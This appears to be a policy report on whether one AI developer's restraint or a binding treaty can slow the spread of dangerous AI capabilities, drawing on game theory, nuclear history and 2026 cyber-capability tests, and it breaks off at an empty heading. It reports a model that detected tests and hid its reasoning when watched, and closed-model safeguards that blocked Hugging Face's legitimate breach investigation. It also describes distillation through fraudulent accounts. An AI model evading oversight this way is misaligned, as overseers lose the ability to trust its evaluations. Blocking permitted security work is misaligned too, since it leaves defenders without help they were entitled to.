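# Restraint by one AI developer or a binding international agreement: lessons from nuclear, biological and cyber technology

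## What counts as restraint, proliferation and a binding agreement

Restraint, in technology policy, is a decision not to build, use, sell or publish something that one could. In artificial intelligence, that decision falls mostly to a few frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Restraint is unilateral when one company or state holds back while its rivals remain free to go ahead. A binding multilateral agreement is a set of rules that several states accept as legal duties. People disagree about whether unilateral restraint can keep a dangerous capability from spreading without such an agreement, and much of the evidence comes from the history of nuclear, biological and cyber technology.

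An AI developer may train a model that can find flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. This ability is dual-use, meaning it can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A company that maintains a web browser could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own code, but a criminal could use it to break in through the same flaws, so the developer has to decide who gets the model. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, faced this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to selected partners for defensive work and did not release it to the general market. It is hard to predict how much such a decision achieves, because other companies train models too.

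### Models, weights and safeguards

A model of this kind consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a page of program code, into an output. Developers produce the weights through training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Training uses compute, meaning both the specialised chips and the calculations they perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and puts the cost of a leading system built from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

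Running a finished model is far cheaper than training it. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a handful to run. Barnett also notes that the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights and a modest number of chips therefore has the capability, without having to train the model.

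Developers of closed models keep that file on their own servers and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, while developers of open-weight models post it for anyone to download, run and alter. Open-weight is a looser term than open source, since the training code and data usually stay private. Safeguards stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, through measures such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts and banning some of them. Most of these depend on the developer controlling the machine the model runs on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates measures against misuse of a deployed system from measures against theft of its weights. It treats protection against misuse as dependent on protection against theft, because a thief can often remove the safeguards with brief further training.

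### How a capability spreads

Proliferation here means the spread of a dangerous capability to further actors, by whatever route. An AI capability has five main routes.

Independent development means that another developer trains its own model. A developer cannot prevent this by restricting access to the model it already has. Independent development also takes less compute every year as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 33,000 in a year's time at the slowest rate and fewer than 2,000 at the fastest.

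Anyone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, though a competent thief would keep the theft secret. A year later, Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report, cited two unnamed sources who placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Companies at that level can repel ordinary attacks but remain exposed to espionage by technically advanced states. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes building models that run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen copy would be hard to use.

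Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A rival needs only customer accounts to do the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

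These attributions come from an interested party. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against entities based mainly in China. China rejects such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article describes a variant that account bans would miss, which is buying logs of conversations that other people held with the model through legitimate accounts. Anthropic asserts that its rivals' progress depends in significant part on extraction but does not measure how much. The technique itself is known to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. It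 adds that distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself push the frontier forward.

Open release makes a model's weights directly available to the public, and nobody can take them back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users but hardly hinders determined ones. How much danger a release adds depends on how capable open models are, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that they were less than a year behind the best closed models. The gap was even smaller on some dangerous knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks.

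Published methods spread know-how without any model. A paper on a more efficient way to train lowers the cost of training for every competent reader. A discovery made with a model can also be dangerous in itself. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use, though these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The companies had gone to the government privately. An official declined to name them, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, and what they had found remained unclear. The restraint here consisted of holding back a piece of mathematics, regardless of what happened to the model that produced it.

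### What a developer can forgo

A developer can stop at any of five points between an idea and a public download. Each row of the table describes a developer that has taken every step above the one it forgoes, and that otherwise goes no further.

| The developer forgoes | What this closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Theft, distillation and release of that model | Independent development |
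| Using it internally | The developer's own use of the model to build a stronger one | Theft of the stored weights; independent development |
| Giving it to selected users | Distillation and misuse through partners' accounts | Theft; independent development |
| Releasing it generally | Distillation and misuse by the mass of customers | Leaks through partners; theft; independent development |
| Publishing weights or methods | Free copying of the model or of the know-how behind it | Distillation through paid access; theft; independent development |

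Independent development appears in every row of the table, and that is the main weakness of restraint by one party. The rows also differ in how far an outsider can trust them, which the table does not show. A company that trains a dangerous model can later delete it, but Barnett argues that other states might have no way to verify that every copy was gone, even if it was. If the company never trains the model, there are no copies to verify. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer on company safety commitments similarly distinguishes between deploying a model and storing it. In its example, a developer should not even store a model that could coach someone through building a weapon of mass destruction if the developer cannot secure it.

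Internal use gets less attention than release, probably because the public never sees it. But a model that automates AI research can speed up work on its owner's next model, and Barnett points out that just running such a model could be enough to drive rapid progress. A company can therefore withhold a model from the public and still use it to extend its lead. Anthropic's staff, for instance, could use an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement.

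Selected access is the hardest of the five to define, because "selected" can mean three firms or three hundred. The partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme through which outsiders could use Mythos Preview, included large technology companies and a bank, as well as over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners use the model through an interface without possessing it, so a developer that regrets its choice of partner can switch off access, which it could not do if it had published the weights.

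### Two scales: how many parties, and how firmly bound

"Unilateral" and "multilateral" describe how many parties hold back. Either kind of restraint can be voluntary or legally binding.

A company's own safety policy is unilateral and voluntary. Many such policies make what the Carnegie Endowment calls if-then commitments, in which the company promises to delay a model that reaches capability X until protections Y are in place. The company can rewrite its policy, and Anthropic's was in its third version by the time of Mythos Preview. Some restraint goes beyond the policy. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release, so the decision rested on the company's judgement alone.

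A joint industry pledge involves more parties than one developer's restraint, but it creates no legal duty. By 2024, sixteen companies had announced that they intended to draw up if-then frameworks before a summit in France the following year. If one had failed to do so, the others would have had grounds for complaint but no legal claim.

Whether a national law counts as unilateral restraint or a binding agreement depends on which parties are considered. A statute that limits frontier models binds every developer within its reach, so a company there need not fear that a domestic competitor will take advantage of its caution. To a foreign government, the same statute looks like one country's restraint, which it is free to exploit. The EU AI Act is law in all twenty-seven member states and applies to foreign companies that place models on the European market, but the United States and China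 have accepted no duties under it. The Act is therefore multilateral and binding among EU members, but a unilateral act by a large bloc in relation to the two countries that matter most at the frontier.

This report counts both the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty as binding multilateral agreements, although the first has no inspection system and the second relies on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A binding agreement may therefore lack verification, the means by which parties check on one another. Some arrangements between states create no legal duty. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) lists the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime among the efforts to control nuclear weapons. Members of both follow common export guidelines as a matter of policy, without a treaty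 obligation. The list also includes the 1996 test-ban treaty, which many states signed but which has never entered into force.

Vermeer finds more broadly that rules for physical assets have worked better than rules for information. This is a problem for AI because model weights are information, and it explains why Barnett's sketch of a verified agreement concentrates on chips. Under it, states would ban training above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and let one another check compliance.

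### Three standards of success

The most demanding standard is prevention, meaning that no further actor obtains the capability. A single developer can hardly promise this while others are free to train their own models, and Anthropic did not promise it. In its announcement of Mythos Preview, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread and presented the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare.

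Delay here means the time between when a developer could have released a capability and when others have it without comparable safeguards. If a developer could release a model in January and an open-weight model with the same ability appears in November, the delay is ten months. If a general release in January would have let a rival distil a copy without safeguards by May, restraint accounts for only six of those months, because the other four would have passed anyway. The delay also has to be useful to someone. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) measures from a later point, when a developer tells governments what its model can do, and holds that society's protection depends on how long malicious or irresponsible actors then take to get the same capability. If the developer in the example told governments nothing until September, defenders would have two months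 before the open-weight model appeared.

A third possibility is that the capability spreads at about the same speed but in a safer form. Customers might get it through a monitored service before anyone can download it, or developers might release it in stages to larger and larger groups. Monitoring can catch dangerous use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts that when Anthropic found users working with Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban the accounts and report them. The developer of a downloaded model would probably never have known. Analysts often judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can each add little risk but together add a lot.

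What counts as "safer" also depends on who needs the capability. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face's staff tried to use advanced closed models to investigate. According to CBS News, the safeguards on those models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

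## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A developer that considers holding back a dangerous model will hear that it would achieve nothing, because a competitor will soon build the same thing. The argument has three premises:

- Rivals will soon reach the capability, whatever one developer does.
- The rivals' version will be no safer.
- A developer that holds back loses its influence over what follows.

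Restraint is useless if rivals soon build an equally dangerous model. It does harm if the developer also loses its influence, because later decisions then fall to companies that were willing to go ahead.

Anthropic has used this argument to explain why it builds AI. In a passage that Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes, the company reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. Governments make the same argument about other countries. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace complained that people who feared advanced AI tended to dismiss the idea of slowing it down before they had thought much about it.

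### How soon rivals would arrive

Falling training costs help developers who are behind. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), by Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, starts from an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a leader stopped and that rate held, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

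The main rivals are closer than that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the American frontier, and argues that they owe much of this closeness to the Americans. It cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones and should therefore lead by about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation removes about half of that lead. Followers can also copy methods that a leader has proven and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

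If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and ChinaTalk thinks the true gap between them might change little. This weakens the claim that rivals will arrive whatever the leader does. However, the article concedes that evidence on distillation is scarce. The calculation also covers only China, and an American competitor with plenty of compute has less need of the leader's outputs.

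A leading AI developer can speed up its rivals by describing what a model can do, as well as by releasing it. When Anthropic publicly described what Mythos Preview could do, every competitor learned that the capability was within reach. It is hard to measure how much time such knowledge saves, but rivals at least learn which line of work is worth funding.

People can also be wrong about how close their rivals are to building a technology. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he came to think the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated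 the German threat.

Even if a rival does build the same AI, one developer's restraint may delay it, and that delay can be valuable. Carlsmith compares the benefits and harms of a year's delay. He supposes that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would end both ordinary deaths, about 0.75% of people a year, and other threats to humanity's survival, a risk of about 0.1% a year. Delay is then worthwhile if each year lowers the risk from uncontrolled AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the early years of a pause would easily achieve that. But his calculation assumes that everyone stops, and one developer acting alone gains less time (the next section measures how much).

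### Whether the rival's version would be worse

Some developers are more careful than others. Carlsmith gives an example in which one country would run a 50% risk of human extinction by building superintelligence, while its competitor would run a 60% risk. If the competitor is certain to go ahead, the more careful country lowers the risk by ten percentage points by building it first.

Each side can believe that it is the careful one, but at most one of them is right. A developer's evidence about its own models may not settle which. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers examined Astra, an OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities. They found that it could tell it was in a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether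 Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. A company in that position has weak grounds for claiming that its model is safer than a rival's.

Another problem with the premise is that the careful developer's model may not replace the rival's. Unless it somehow prevents the rival's model, the world ends up with both. If the 50% and 60% risks in the example were independent, the chance that at least one project ended in disaster would be 80%. The combined risk would probably be lower in practice, because developers use similar methods and their failures would overlap. It would still exceed the risk from the rival alone unless the careful developer's project failed only when the rival's did.

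### What a developer loses by holding back

Rodriguez argues that every week a company waits, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual advantages of being first: a company can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and staff.

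Askell and colleagues also concede that these advantages may not exist. A follower can use the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait for clearer rules, and some economists hold that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. They therefore present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases.

How much influence a developer loses also depends on its starting position. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", which means slowing down while still ahead, from "dropping out of the race", which means accepting that it will fall behind. A developer that burns a lead keeps its place only while the lead lasts. One that drops out can still publish safety research, but the remaining companies will keep creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

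Influence is also worth having only if the developer eventually uses it, and a company that keeps racing to preserve its influence never does. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework contains a version of this problem. According to Rodriguez, it allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The least careful company could then lower the standard for the others.

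### Two developers, two games

Game theory helps show when fear of a rival justifies racing. Suppose two developers each choose to restrain or to race. The table gives the first developer's payoffs, and the second developer's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer restrains | 4 | 0 |
| The developer races | 5, or 3 with a sanction | 1 |

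Without the sanction, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both developers race and get 1 each, although both could have had 4 by holding back. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

If a sanction cuts the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3, and the rival restrains with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 from racing. Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 2*p* + 1, which means *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, both restraining or both racing, because each developer does best by matching the other.

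The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing the racer or rewarding the restrainer. In the assurance game the payoffs already favour mutual restraint, but the developers need confidence in each other, which inspections, open reporting or a record of kept promises can supply. Protecting a developer that restrains itself alone would also help. If a lone restrainer got 0.5 instead of 0, restraint in the assurance game would require only a one-third probability that the other developer will hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing would still be the better choice after the same change. Askell and colleagues argue that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

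The effect of a sanction also depends on who is sanctioned. In the example, it falls only on a developer that races while the other restrains. Retaliation might work this way, since a developer that is racing too can hardly punish its rival for it. A law that took two points from anyone who raced would also cut the payoff of mutual racing from 1 to −1. The expected payoff from racing would then be 4*p* − 1, which is always less than the 4*p* from restraint, so restraint would no longer depend on trust.

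Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, use a general version of this table. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else. They identify five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number above:

- more trust that the other will cooperate (a higher *p*)
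- more to gain from mutual cooperation (a higher 4)
- less to lose from cooperating alone (a higher 0)
- less to gain from exploiting the other's cooperation (a lower 5)
- more to lose if nobody cooperates (a lower 1)

A close race makes cooperation harder, because a small lead is easy to overturn and cheating is therefore more rewarding. Cooperation becomes easier if companies face the same choice repeatedly, because the threat of retaliation lowers the reward for racing alone. A prisoner's dilemma can then come to resemble a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could remove this benefit, because companies might face the choice only once.

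Whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. Carlsmith argues that people assume one too readily. In his example of two countries, the risk of extinction is 10% if neither rushes and 50% if one rushes alone. If a country values extinction at 0 and survival under its own leadership at 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a world that neither side dominates. Restraint is better if that shared world is worth more than about 0.56. If the shared world's value is midway between the values of the two countries' victories, a country would prefer to rush only if it valued a world led by its rival less than a ninth as much as a world it led itself.

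That result holds only if both sides believe the risk figures. A side that thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever the other does and, as Carlsmith notes, would not even want a mutual slowdown. This situation fits neither of the two games and is worse than both. He adds that when the game is a stag hunt, announcing that the other side is bound to defect can cause the defection.

### What makes a race more dangerous

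Developers can also reduce safety by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

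If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them and *µ* is how much skill counts. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A larger *µ* also lowers the risk, because a team gains less by neglecting safety when skill counts for more.

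More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. With two teams and the same starting values, the risk rises from a half to two thirds when each team knows its own capability, and it is also two thirds when every team knows everyone's. In that second case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (an enmity of 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2.

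More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make it safer when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The model gives some support for leaving the race. With *µ* and *e* at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 80% to 75%. This gain is real but modest for a company that has given up its business. The model also has a single finishing line, and its teams cannot make agreements or punish one another.

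Askell and colleagues want companies to be open about their intentions and conduct so that others will trust them. The danger in the race model comes from knowledge of capabilities, so a developer could in principle publish its precautions and keep quiet about its lead. In practice this is difficult, because a thorough report on why an AI model needs precautions also describes what the model can do.

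### The unilateralist's curse

Someone may go ahead even if no developer cares about winning. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. They imagine several agents who all want only the common good and can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent honestly estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and some get it wrong. If the step is in fact harmful, it happens as soon as one agent wrongly thinks it beneficial, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average.

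If each of *N* developers independently has a probability *p* of releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If there are five developers and *p* is 20%, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one release is about 67%.

A developer that holds back for good lowers the chance of release from 100% to 59%, so its restraint makes a difference even if the 67% figure looks like support for the claim that someone will do it anyway. The 67% doesn't describe the result of either choice open to the developer. If it releases the model, release is certain, and if it never does, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the other four will.

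The formula assumes that the five developers decide independently, so it leaves out influences that could raise or lower the chance of a release. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they may make the same mistakes. If all five always made the same decision, the chance of a release would be 20%, the same as for one developer. Developers also watch one another, and one that expects others to release may lower its own standards. If this raised each developer's chance of releasing from 20% to 30%, the chance of at least one release would be 83%. A visible decision to hold back could have the opposite effect.

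Using one figure for every developer also ignores the differences between them. One reckless developer with a 60% chance of release and four cautious ones with 10% each also average 20%, but the chance that at least one of them releases is 74%. Persuading the reckless developer would then reduce that chance far more than making the other four even more careful.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. Agents can share their evidence before they decide. They can discount their own optimism, because an agent who is alone in favour is probably mistaken. Or they can defer to a vote or an institution, even when they privately disagree. National law can serve as that institution for companies within one country, but the same problem arises among countries, because the government with the most favourable view of a technology is most likely to allow it.

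The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when a decision needs everyone's consent. A treaty that takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it can fail because one of them is mistakenly pessimistic about it. A binding agreement that requires unanimity therefore replaces a bias toward action with a bias toward inaction.

Bostrom and colleagues call their advice against acting alone the principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticises the principle, citing their admission that history does not clearly support it. People who defied their peers have often done good, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They answer that past societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. The criticism is weaker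 for a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, because a single misjudgement could cause lasting harm.

### From an excuse for racing to a case for law

By late 2026, the heads of the leading companies were citing fear of their rivals as a reason for regulation. In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block training or release. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." In the terms of the game, he wants a penalty that applies to every racer. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards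 before each new threshold.

Amodei acted despite the lack of a law. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Anthropic could evidently hold back for a short time, but that does not show it could do so for a year.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while firms with many small custom models cannot. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the essay appeared, so it does have a commercial interest. But Sacks's objection concerns who would pay for the rules and leaves open whether companies would restrain themselves without them. Connor Martin doubted that they would,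 because their incentives conflict, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

Between countries, an offer of restraint also has to be believed. When American executives called for a slower pace in September, China dismissed it as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In an assurance game, such distrust does damage even if the offer is sincere, because it makes each side think the other is less likely to hold back.

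ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for China, since limits on compute would shrink its lead but probably not eliminate it. Carlsmith is less confident, because he thinks foreign competition limits what national rules can achieve. He supports serious efforts at international restraint, but warns that they could concentrate power dangerously or let authoritarian states gain ground. His main practical doubt is about verification. A country might be able to confirm that a rival was not building new data centres, but ruling out secret research into better training methods would be much harder.

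## How long one developer's restraint has delayed others

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version and held back the largest one, which had 1.5 billion weights. It released bigger versions in May and August. That same August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published a replica of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full-size model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

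OpenAI held GPT-2 back for almost nine months, but two outsiders produced their own version in about six. They worked from OpenAI's published description, and the training was cheap. A leading model in 2026 costs thousands of times as much, so two people could not afford to replicate one. GPT-2 also proved much less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, which makes it a poor test of whether a delay is useful.

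### Nine weeks of selected access

In 2026 Anthropic restricted a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to the partners in Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits for finding flaws in important software. Ordinary customers could not use an Anthropic model of this class until nine weeks later, on 9 June, when the company put Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, on general release. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports, however, that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 two weeks after that date.

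How long such a restriction can matter depends on how far ahead the model is. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen tests of hacking skill into a single index. Most measure exploit development, in which a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

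If progress had continued at the old pace, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's score in early November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. That estimate may be too late, because progress was probably speeding up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking task, in expert working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. If they were the start of one, rivals would match Mythos Preview's score sooner than the November estimate.

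Some people comparing the same models concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes much of this disagreement to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Several testers had used an early checkpoint, a copy saved before development was finished, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger.

Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models. On the six longest tasks in AISI's standard set, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. The gap between them became visible only when researchers built harder tests.

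### Closed rivals

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI compared GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. A model starts with a foothold in the network and must plan and carry out the whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

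With so few attempts, two equally good models could differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. A harder range called "Cooling Tower" gives better evidence of a gap. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten, according to Epoch AI.

We can learn little from GPT-5.5 about the effect of Anthropic's restraint. Given how long training takes, OpenAI must have done nearly all the work before 7 April. It would have reached the same point on the same day even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone.

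By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. That was three months after Anthropic's announcement, the shortest delay in Epoch AI's estimated range, although this is only one test.

That summer, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026, last updated 12 August). It counts four publicly released closed models that had completed "The Last Ones". The best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, matching or slightly exceeding Mythos Preview's result.

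The same assessment uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The tester describes a flaw and the model has to build an attack on it, with partial credit for each stage it reaches. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models reached this stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

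Anthropic's lead over other closed developers on the network test lasted about four months at most. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to see what the models could do, and paying customers got versions with the safeguards on. A rival that sells its model with safeguards ends the first developer's monopoly on a capability but not necessarily the delay, which lasts until others have the capability without comparable safeguards. Open-weight models are therefore the more important comparison.

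### Open-weight models before the jump

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag of open models at 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The lower figure of four months comes from 70 short tasks, which cover skills such as exploiting websites and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a person with some technical background but little or no security experience, and eight require an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task and a fixed limit on how much text it could process. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which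 is five months older.

The upper figure comes from the simulated networks. On one of them, "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Anthropic model. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

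CAISI separately reached a similar conclusion, rating GLM-5.2's hacking ability as level with that of Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in CAISI's comparison since early 2025, Chinese models have kept improving but have always been behind American ones.

AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Safeguards barely interfered, since testers just asked again when V4-Pro sometimes refused a task. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

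If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between 7 August and 7 November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of projection because the open models in its comparison had caught up only with closed models from before the jump in April, which doesn't show how soon they would match models from after it. That jump was unusually large, so open models may need longer to close the gap than the four months they have taken to close an ordinary one.

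### The search for a match

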